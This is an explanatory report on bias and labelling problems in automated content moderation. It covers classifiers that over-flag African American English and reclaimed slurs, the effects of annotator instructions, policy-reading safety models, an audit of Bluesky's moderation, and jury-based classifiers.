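|---|---|---|
| 2017 data: called offensive, though workers disagreed | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2018 data: called abusive, though workers disagreed | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2017 data: passed as harmless, though workers disagreed | 1.1% | 7.9% |
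| 2018 data: passed as normal, though workers disagreed | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too harsh on tweets in African American English and too lenient on white-aligned tweets. These errors are measured against the crowd workers' labels, which may themselves be unfair.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections, including the same two. They ran each classifier on repeated random samples of tweets in the two kinds of English. These are the rates for one label from each collection:

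| Training data | Label | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The only significant gap in the other direction was for racism, which the first classifier flagged in 0.3% of white-aligned tweets and 0.1% of AAE tweets. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the table shows the classifiers' flag rates but not their error rates. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people swear or insult one another.

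To allow for differences in word use, the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same word. The form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many Black speakers use casually, appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets with that word, most of the gaps shrank, and the classifier trained on the 2017 data labeled 57.8% of the AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing a common sexist slur, the classifier trained on the 2018 data labeled 7.4% of the AAE tweets as hate speech and only 2.7% of the others. Differences in the use of a few words therefore explain only part of the gap.

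### Guessing a dialect from a tweet

Twitter didn't record people's race or dialect, so both studies used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016. They collected 59 million tweets with locations attached and matched each one to census figures for its neighbourhood. The model learned which words were more common where more Black, white, Hispanic or Asian people lived, so it could estimate how much of any tweet's language was typical of each group. Davidson's team kept only users whose tweets averaged at least 80% on the Black or the white measure.

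A neighbourhood is only a rough guide to someone's race, and many Black Americans don't write in AAE or use it only some of the time. Short tweets are especially hard to classify. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) uses the same data and lists examples of tweets that the model classified as AAE. One is just "Smh", a common abbreviation of "shaking my head", which the model gave a 90% probability of being AAE.

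A more serious problem is that the model may use the same words to recognize AAE that annotators use to recognize abuse. If people in mostly Black neighbourhoods use a particular swear word more often, that word makes a tweet look both more like AAE and more offensive. Some of the correlation between dialect and offensiveness would then come from the swear word alone. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed to their results.

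One of Sap's tests avoids the dialect model by using 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, 374 of them African American. The classifier trained on the 2017 data gave African Americans' tweets an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, about 1.5 times the 13.5% average for white people's tweets. When the researchers used the dialect model on a different set of tweets, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%, a ratio of about 2.1. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the dialect model, although the model may exaggerate it. The smaller gap in the survey test could also mean that Black users often tweet in standard English.

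### Annotators who misread the dialect

Crowd workers usually see a tweet without knowing who wrote it. Sap and colleagues tested whether more information would change the workers' answers. They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race.

Workers who saw only the tweet said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who knew the tweet's dialect and 30.1% among those who considered the author's race. Considering the author's race also made workers less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally, but knowing the dialect had no significant effect on that answer.

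The tweets were the same, so the added information must have caused the change, but that doesn't prove the new answers were better. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, learning that "his ass" can mean "him" is a good reason to change an answer.

Annotators' own beliefs seem to matter less than one might expect when they rate posts in AAE. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts, five of them in AAE without swear words. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

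Raters' beliefs mattered much more for posts that attacked Black people. For those posts, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was −0.57, so raters with more racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less racist.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and this time the posts in African American English (AAE) could include swearing and slurs. Conservative participants rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did. Hiring annotators of a different race might therefore help less than telling annotators which dialect they are reading, although these studies did not compare the two remedies.

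The labellers' language skills may matter too, since someone who learned English at school may never have come across AAE. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the workers who labelled the 2018 collection were in Venezuela, and that its creators didn't check whether this affected the labels.

### Swear words, grammar and missing examples

African American English (AAE) differs from standard American English in both grammar and vocabulary. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) treats the two as separate possible causes of the bias. "She at the library studying" leaves out "is", as AAE allows, but has no rude words. "I saw his ass yesterday" has standard grammar and one rude word. If only sentences like the second are wrongly flagged, better handling of profanity would solve most of the problem. If AAE grammar also triggers flags,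 AAE speakers could be flagged however politely they write.

The keyword comparison suggests that vocabulary matters a lot. Annotators also disagree about how offensive swearing is, whatever the dialect. In the study of 641 people, those with more traditional values found ordinary swearing more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. A classifier trained on their labels would penalize people who swear for emphasis, and would penalize communities more where this is more common.

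A third cause is a shortage of harmless AAE in the training data. The 2017 collection came from a Twitter search for terms on a hate speech list. Some of those terms are common in AAE, so the search found many AAE tweets, but mainly ones containing the terms. An AAE tweet about a late bus would rarely have been included.

In Sap's results, the classifier trained on that collection matched the workers' labels on 94.3% of AAE tweets, even though it called 46.3% of the non-offensive ones offensive. This is possible only if non-offensive tweets made up at most about 12% of the AAE test tweets (5.7 ÷ 46.3), so a model that called every AAE tweet offensive would have agreed with the workers at least about 88% of the time. As with "gay" in Jigsaw's early data, learning to recognize the exceptions would have done little to improve the model's accuracy.

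Newer models learn from much more text, but AAE is still scarce in it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because developers' data-cleaning filters remove it disproportionately.

### Slurs used within a group

The models in the earlier test of reclaimed slurs may have had no information about who wrote each post. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether supplying that information would help.

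In one study, researchers took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with eight different LGBTQ+ slurs in turn. Six transgender or non-binary annotators shared the work of judging whether each resulting post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and whether it would be harmful if the author didn't. They called 15.5% of posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second. Their instructions account for some of this difference, because most of the listed kinds of harm, including attacking a minority, applied only to authors outside the group.

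The researchers then compared five models with these judgements. When the prompt didn't mention the author, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.18 for posts by group members, while flagging every post would have given about 0.16. Its results imply that it flagged roughly four in five of the harmless posts.

Stating that the author belonged to the group helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more, raising the precision of Meta's LLaMA 2 from 0.19 to 0.40 while lowering its recall from 0.90 to 0.78. By the same calculation, LLaMA 2 went from flagging about 70% of the harmless posts to about 20%, but it missed more of the harmful ones.

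Dorn and colleagues also report that the models did worst on posts that clearly came from a group member, such as one containing "some of us". The best F1 score on these was 0.24. But judging by the published recall figures, only about 15 of the 464 posts seem to have been harmful, and precision tends to be low when harmful posts are so rare. GPT-3.5 appears to have flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this group, which is bad but better than its overall rate, so it may have picked up the clues to group membership to some extent.

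All these figures measure error relative to the annotators' judgements. They are probably higher than they would be for everyday posts, because the researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. A real platform would also have to find out who belongs to which group. Many people don't want to tell a company that they are transgender, and an abuser could lie about belonging to a group.

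### Removing dialect from a classifier

If a classifier has learned to treat AAE as a sign of abuse, engineers can try to make it ignore the dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) proposed doing this with adversarial training, in which two parts of a system work against each other. In general, the method works like this:

1. A dialect model estimates whether each training tweet is in AAE.
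2. The classifier converts each tweet into a list of numbers that summarizes it.
3. One part of the system uses those numbers to predict whether annotators called the tweet abusive. Another part, the adversary, uses them to guess the dialect.
4. Training adjusts the summary so that the first prediction gets better and the adversary's guess gets worse.

A common way to write the goal is to minimize

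abuse error − λ × dialect error

where λ sets how much weight the system gives to hiding the dialect. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is very large, the system may discard useful information about abuse in order to hide the dialect.

The method can stop a classifier from penalizing a harmless AAE spelling just because it often appears beside insults, but it can't do much about wrong labels. If workers labeled "I saw his ass yesterday" offensive, the classifier is still counted as correct when it agrees with them. It can flag the sentence without detecting the dialect, because "ass" also appears in rude tweets by white people.

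Faulty labels also make it hard to tell whether the method worked. If the corrected classifier passed that tweet, the test data would count this as a missed case of abuse, so an improvement for AAE speakers would look like a loss of accuracy.

The dialect estimates add errors. Both this study and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) relied on the 2016 model for these estimates. If that model treats swearing as evidence of AAE, hiding the dialect also partly hides swearing, some of which is part of real abuse.

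To relabel the data, engineers would pick out the tweets that are probably in AAE, have people who understand the dialect judge them again, and retrain the classifier on the new labels. The experiment with crowd workers suggests that this could change many labels, since the share of AAE tweets that workers thought could offend someone fell by more than a fifth when they were simply told the dialect. Relabelling wouldn't add ordinary AAE tweets that the original search had missed, so engineers would have to collect those separately.

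### Perspective and German

A language can also get high toxicity scores for reasons unrelated to its speakers' swearing or annotators' attitudes. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) found this with German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The tweets had a median Perspective score of 0.132, while their machine translations into English had a median of 0.012.

Translation software might tone down insults, so the researchers ran the same comparison with Italian. Italian tweets and their English translations got nearly the same scores. When they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, even though encyclopaedia entries are rarely toxic.

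German scores were also distributed oddly. Scores in other languages varied smoothly, but ten values, identical to eight decimal places, accounted for more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained the pattern. This looks like a technical fault, though outsiders couldn't inspect the model to find the cause.

The researchers took 10,000 of the German tweets and simulated removing everything above a given score. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Across all thresholds, the median increase was about 430% for tweets and 410% for users. Nogara and colleagues describe this as four times more, though an increase of 430% literally means more than five times as many. The study calculated these removals from scores, so it doesn't show that any site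 removed the tweets.

### Dialect tests in 2025 and 2026

In the most direct recent test of African American English (AAE), Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. Toxic-bert is an older kind of classifier, an open model trained on comments from Jigsaw. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard American English. But the median for AAE was about 0.05, so most of the AAE tweets would have passed at any ordinary threshold. Ghimire calculated false positive rates by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Some surely weren't, so the study provides better evidence about toxicity scores than about false positives.

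Commercial services make mistakes with dialect too. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. The researchers read 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged and sorted them by the likely reason. Dialect accounted for 1% of Google's mistakes and 5% to 7% of the other four services' mistakes. Slurs accounted for 5% to 23%, and reclaimed language accounted for another 10% of OpenAI's mistakes.

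The percentages give these errors as a share of all mistakes, so they don't show how often the services flag harmless AAE. If AAE made up 1% of the harmless test texts, a 7% share of the mistakes would be a serious bias, but if it made up 10%, there might be no bias.

Language models also treat AAE differently outside moderation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that all preferred to continue AAE texts in standard English. Grammar triggered this preference most strongly, which suggests that newer models respond to more than rude words. Preferring one dialect isn't the same as calling the other harmful, so a moderation test could have a different result.

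The same study warns that most tests use AAE translated automatically from standard English, which understates the effect of real AAE. A moderator could therefore pass such a test and still make mistakes with real posts. Tests based on identity words could also miss the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes earlier research in which GPT-4 and similar models described Black people positively when a prompt mentioned race, but negatively when only the dialect suggested it.

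None of these recent studies measures how often a current language-model moderator flags harmless posts by real AAE speakers, or counts how many posts are removed. Dorn's team cites earlier research that found platforms disproportionately removed posts by transgender people, but that isn't evidence about AAE. The 2019 results make a bias against AAE plausible in today's systems, but they can't show how large it is.

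There is better recent evidence for differences between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. Two of the researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems. Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences. Some were harmless but looked like hate speech, such as a sentence quoting a slur to condemn it. Others were hateful but had no slurs, swearing or direct insults.

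The results for the two largest models include:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The errors counted here are disagreements with the test's labels. The test's harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so the models would flag far fewer ordinary posts. Both models were built to check requests to chatbots rather than to moderate social media. Results are slightly worse in German than in English, but the German results are not nearly as bad as Perspective's, which supports the idea that Perspective had a fault of its own.

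The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was much better than the smallest version at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones in nine of the eleven languages, but it was still close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script. Sabadin and colleagues point out that judging a system only by its false positives would hide this. Both models in the table missed more of the hate in Hindi than in any other language, but they also flagged harmless sentences least often in Hindi, so Hindi speakers would appear to be the best treated of the eleven groups if only false positives were counted.

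## Can labels record whether a written rule was broken?

Reports and toxicity ratings record people's reactions to a post. A platform could instead give its labellers a written rule and ask whether the post breaks it. Labellers might then have to clear a post they can't stand, or mark one they find civil as a violation.

### Giving an impression or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named the two approaches. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, and disagreement is information about what people believe. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one view, set out in guidelines, whether or not they share it, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear.

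A survey of what people find hateful and a system that adapts to each reader both need descriptive labels, while a platform that enforces one set of rules needs prescriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues criticize most dataset creators for never choosing between the two, which leaves them with labels that neither capture a range of beliefs nor reflect any one belief consistently.

Three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 tweets to compare the approaches. The tweets came from the 2017 collection in which crowd workers had labeled so much African American English offensive. One group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful. The other two said whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other only a short definition.

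| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Like Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance. The percentages look better than the kappas because one answer made up most of the responses. In the first group, people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time.

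The short definition didn't help. Labellers given it disagreed about mostly the same tweets as labellers asked for their feelings, so they probably relied on their feelings too. Telling labellers to apply a rule isn't enough if the rule leaves most of the decision to them.

### Judging facts and judging violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that results are harsher when labellers answer only factual questions, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and software works out whether the answers add up to a violation. A platform might use this method, without mentioning the rule to labellers, to try to keep their feelings out of the labels.

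The researchers invented four codes, covering office and school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments in online forums. Each code prohibited three features. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 crowd workers judge every item in each of two ways. Some workers saw only the list of features and marked which were present, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any of them. Others saw the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then picked their reasons from the same list.

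In all four settings, the labels from workers who saw only the features showed more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The effect was weakest for online comments, with significantly different verdicts on only 3.5% of them, compared with 37.8% of meals.

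Missing context doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers told another group that the goal was to judge whether a comment was "respectful", the share of comments with significantly different verdicts rose to about 10%.

Judged against the workers' direct verdicts, models trained on factual labels wrongly flagged more violations in every setting than models trained on the verdicts. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels. For comments, switching a small model from factual labels to direct verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a much larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

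Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know that someone will be found at fault. Unlike a factual error, a wrong verdict may hurt a person. They didn't test this explanation. Also, "harsher" here means harsher than the workers' own verdicts, which a platform might consider too lenient. If the model will enforce a rule, the labellers should see the rule and know that they are judging violations of it.

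The researchers call their facts-only method "descriptive", but Röttger's team use the word differently. The researchers would call even Röttger's detailed guidelines descriptive, because the question was whether a tweet met a definition of hate speech, not whether it broke a rule.

### Taking a rule apart

A rule against hate speech combines several questions, and labellers can get any of them wrong. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) suggests defining hate through separate criteria and choosing which to use based on the data's purpose.

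Suppose a platform has this rule: "Do not call for people to lose their rights, home, job or safety because of their religion, ethnicity, sex, sexuality or disability. You may quote such a call in order to report or oppose it." Here are two invented posts:

- Heated: "Every minister who voted for this asylum bill is a spineless liar. Throw the whole rotten lot out in May."
- Polite: "I've nothing against my Muslim neighbours, but the council really should stop renting flats to Muslims."

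| Question | Heated post | Polite post |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the target? | Ministers who backed a bill | Muslims |
| Does the rule protect them as a group? | No | Yes |
| What does the author do? | Insults them and wants them voted out | Asks the council to refuse them housing |
| How severe is it? | They would lose office | Many families could lose a home |
| What does the context add? | There is an election in May | The thread is about council housing |
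| Does an exception apply? | None needed | No, the author is not quoting anyone |
| Does it break the rule? | No | Yes |

A model that scored the posts for toxicity would probably rank them in the opposite order. The question about exceptions matters more for the mother who wrote that a man at the bus stop had told her son to go back to Africa. His words might break the rule, but she is quoting them to report what he did. Asking about exceptions also protects counterspeech that quotes a hateful claim.

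Separate answers also show where labellers disagree. Two people who reach different verdicts may agree that a post calls for an eviction but differ over who "those people" are. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they record it with the label. A platform that later repealed one clause of a rule could then find the labels that depended on it.

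Balagopalan and colleagues would object to going much further, because they argue that judging a violation is a single act that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying logic to them. A form can allow for this by showing labellers the whole rule and asking them for a verdict, instead of calculating the verdict from their other answers. When the researchers checked, asking for the verdict before or after the questions about the facts made no significant difference. If a labeller's verdict contradicts their other answers, a second reviewer can look at the post.

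Severity is a matter of degree, so it doesn't suit a yes-or-no question. A hate speech scale developed at the University of California, Berkeley, combines annotators' answers to questions on topics such as insults, dehumanization and violence into one continuous score, and adjusts for how strict each annotator is. A platform could use such a score to choose between a warning and a removal, but it would still have to decide where on the scale a violation begins.

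### Models that read the policy

A conventional classifier has to infer the platform's policy from labelled posts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes publicly downloadable models that instead take the policy and a post together, reason about them in writing and return a verdict. A platform can change the rule by editing the policy text instead of collecting new labels.

Labels still matter in building such a model. OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool that it had trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

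OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the internal tool 52.2%. On an easier, older moderation dataset, the larger model had an F1 score of 82.9%. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than these models, and that reasoning about every post on a platform takes a lot of time and computing power.

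OpenAI reduces the cost by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines. On a social network, this could bring the old problem back if the first filter reacts to anger, because a polite call to refuse Muslims housing may never reach the model that could recognize it as a violation. Smaller models that apply a written policy may make such filtering less necessary. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced one that scores several categories in a single pass and is fast enough for live chat.

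Models still have difficulty with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with its own policy. In the easier version, a policy had about 16 independent rules. The harder version added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The figures show how often a model identified exactly the rules that had been broken, usually five or six.

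| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |

The test is strict because one mistake among 29 rules counts as failure. When there were exceptions, breaking up the policy helped both models and almost fully restored the smaller one's performance. Some of the gain came from the researchers deciding beforehand which parts of the policy were relevant to each rule.

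On independent rules, GPT-5.5 typically erred by matching words without checking who had said what. It sometimes attributed a view to the chatbot when the chatbot had denied it or was reporting someone else's claim. On a social network, the same mistake would flag people who quote abuse. When rules had exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to trigger an exception and ignored context showing that it didn't apply. Stronger models have appeared since, and letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer improved its results on the harder policies.

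### What Bluesky catches and misses

Bluesky, a Twitter-like social network, publishes a record of the moderation labels it attaches to posts, so outsiders can check its decisions. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited its labels from 2025 in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. Software applies most labels for sexual or graphic images within seconds. Moderators apply "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" by hand, with median delays of 8 to 13 days.

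The researchers drew one sample of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine kinds of harm, and another of 1,000 chosen at random from all posts. Two researchers judged each post against Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled disagreements.

The researchers considered 83.7% of the labelled posts harmful, a precision of 0.837. Precision was perfect for pornography and 0.892 for threats, but only 0.667 for intolerance and 0.509 for rudeness. The last two figures may understate the precision of Bluesky's labels, because the researchers saw each post on its own. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, and the moderators may have seen the rest of the thread.

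Sampling evenly across label categories revealed the less accurate labels. About 70% of the labels Bluesky applied were for pornography. Weighting each category by how often Bluesky used it would raise the overall precision to about 95%, even though half of the "rude" labels could still be wrong.

Only the random sample can show what Bluesky missed. The researchers found 27 harmful posts in it, and Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22.2%. With so few harmful posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%, but even at 41%, Bluesky would miss most of the harmful posts.

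All six had labels that software applies. The researchers placed ten of the 27 posts in categories that the software handles, so Bluesky caught none of the other 17. Moderators mostly see posts that users report or other systems flag. A written rule can improve the verdict on those posts, but reports still affect which posts moderators review, unless the platform adds a random sample like the one described earlier for correcting report labels.

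An outside service scores each image on about a hundred visual categories, and Bluesky's software applies labels when certain scores reach fixed cut-offs, without checking the image against the written policy. The researchers found 336 unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones and judged 36 of them to be harmful posts that Bluesky had missed. Of those, 22 had a score that fell below its cut-off, and the other 14 scored high in a category for which Bluesky had no rule. The software also doesn't take context into account, so it applied the "self-harm" label to some posts that shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back as political commentary.

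### Instructions and examples

A companion study from September 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested whether general-purpose AI models could do better. The researchers labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand. They prompted the models with either written instructions or short label definitions accompanied by ten examples of Bluesky's past decisions for each label and ten safe posts.

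The instructions came in three parts: 242 words of label definitions, Bluesky's community guidelines, and about 1,200 words of detail, including exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers compiled the third part from other documents. The exceptions allow users to criticize politicians harshly if the criticism has substance, and to swear at a situation if they aren't attacking a person or group.

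With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers had. Adding the detail roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%. Like the people in Röttger's experiment, the models needed more than a short definition. These are some of the results on random posts, with the full instructions or the best set of examples:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
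|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, instructions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, instructions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6, instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini's F1 score is nearly three times Bluesky's, but the two make different mistakes. The figures imply that Gemini found about 16 harmful posts and wrongly flagged about 13 others, while Bluesky found about three and wrongly flagged none. A platform that mainly wants to avoid punishing innocent users might not want to switch to Gemini, at least without a person checking the flags. Because these counts are so small, the narrower differences in the table are unreliable, and Bluesky's recall can be 0.12 here and 0.222 in the audit.

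Instructions and examples worked about equally well for Gemini, but examples cost 2.7 times as much. For GPT-5.6, examples cost 32 times as much. The models did worse when the examples were the past decisions most similar to each new post, because they flagged too many posts, particularly as rude. They may have been copying doubtful decisions, since the audit's researchers disagreed with about half of Bluesky's "rude" labels, but the study didn't test this.

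### When the rule or the reader is at fault

Accurate labels reproduce any bias in the rule. The detailed policy in the Bluesky study counts a woman's visible nipple as nudity but not a man's, so a model that followed it perfectly would always treat the two differently. Some people think that distinction is reasonable and others think it is sexist. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines at least let outsiders see and challenge the belief behind the labels, but they also warn that a platform writing guidelines can easily ignore minority views.

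A rule can also prohibit conflict itself. Bluesky's "rude" label covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". Even perfectly accurate labels for this rule would measure rudeness more than harm, and a model trained on them would suppress quarrels just as a toxicity model does.

There is good evidence that some models accept a written policy as input but don't follow it closely, and keep older patterns of flagging instead. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, flagged 15% of posts from trusted organizations such as news outlets and universities, none of which the researchers considered harmful. Given Bluesky's policy, it flagged 4.5%, but the general model Meta built it from flagged only 2% under the same policy. Shieldstral, which Mistral trained to accept any policy, flagged 34% of random posts, although the researchers judged fewer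 than 3% harmful.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for this problem directly by showing a model the same image under two policies that require opposite decisions. A model that gives the same answer both times must be wrong once, probably because it is relying on what it learned in training. A platform could run a similar test with angry political posts, using one policy that prohibits insults and another that prohibits only threats. If the model kept flagging the insults under the second policy, it would be reacting to the conflict instead of applying the rule.

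Vague wording is harder to fix by choosing a better model. When Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disputes and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. The written rule seems too vague to decide such cases, so people and models have to rely on their own sense of what is rude.

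Moderators seem to apply such rules beyond their wording too. Bluesky defines intolerance as discrimination against protected groups, and its guidelines don't list political allegiance as a protected characteristic. But when Singh's team sorted the posts labelled "intolerant" by theme, the posts in one cluster mocked Donald Trump's supporters. Some posts in related clusters used a slur against disabled people, which the rule may well cover, so we can't tell from the clusters alone how many labels were wrong.

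Investigating disagreements between reviewers can help a platform improve its rules. In the companion study, the two main annotators began with 100 practice posts and wrote down how to decide the difficult cases. They then disagreed about 31 of the 1,000 random posts, settled 21 of those by discussion and used what they learned to refine the guidelines. They had the advantage of having written the guidelines together, so a platform would also have to check that reviewers who didn't help write them could reach the same verdicts from the text alone.

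## Can a system be trained on disagreement, or on other social goals?

A written rule gives each post one verdict, and a majority vote among labellers hides those who disagreed. Engineers have tried keeping every labeller's answer and choosing later whose should count. They have also tried rewarding posts that opposing camps both like, and ranking posts to reduce one specific social harm. Each method still relies on something a computer can record, which may or may not track harm better than reports do.

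### Who calls a comment toxic

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, paid 17,280 Americans to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. The researchers had chosen to include many borderline comments, so people would probably agree more often about ordinary ones.

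Some of the disagreement was related to people's identities and experiences. The table shows how several traits changed the odds that someone would call a comment at least moderately toxic, with other traits held constant.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Considers religion very important | Considers it unimportant | × 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | × 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic comments | Hasn't | × 1.48 |
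| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | × 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | × 1.02 (not significant) |
| Has seen other people targeted | Hasn't | × 0.78 |

If a rater who isn't LGBTQ+ would call 20% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would call about 29% toxic. This difference doesn't show which rater is right. Someone who has been harassed may recognize a threat that others miss, or may have become wary of harmless remarks.

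Demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement. When Kumar's team gave each person their own threshold for Perspective scores, accuracy improved by 86% on average. Setting one threshold per demographic group improved it by only 22%.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used the same ratings to build a system that lets a moderator choose whose judgement a classifier should imitate. It works in four steps:

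1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, based on the text, the rater's earlier answers and traits such as race, gender and politics.
2. The moderator fills a jury by trait, for example with six women and six men.
3. The software draws raters who fit those seats, predicts each one's score and averages the scores.
4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median result.

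Take the invented comment "Gay couples are perfectly nice, but they shouldn't teach five-year-olds." Suppose the model predicts an average score of 1.6 from LGBTQ+ raters and 0.7 from everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 4. The comment counts as toxic if the jury's average is above 1.

| LGBTQ+ jurors | Other jurors | Average score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.85 | Not toxic |
| 4 | 8 | 1.00 | Not toxic |
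| 5 | 7 | 1.08 | Toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 1.15 | Toxic |

The first jury roughly matches the people who rated the comments, 16% of whom were LGBTQ+. Gordon's system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, in this case giving three more seats to LGBTQ+ raters. A moderator can then see that the decision depends on who judges the comment, which a conventional toxicity score would not show.

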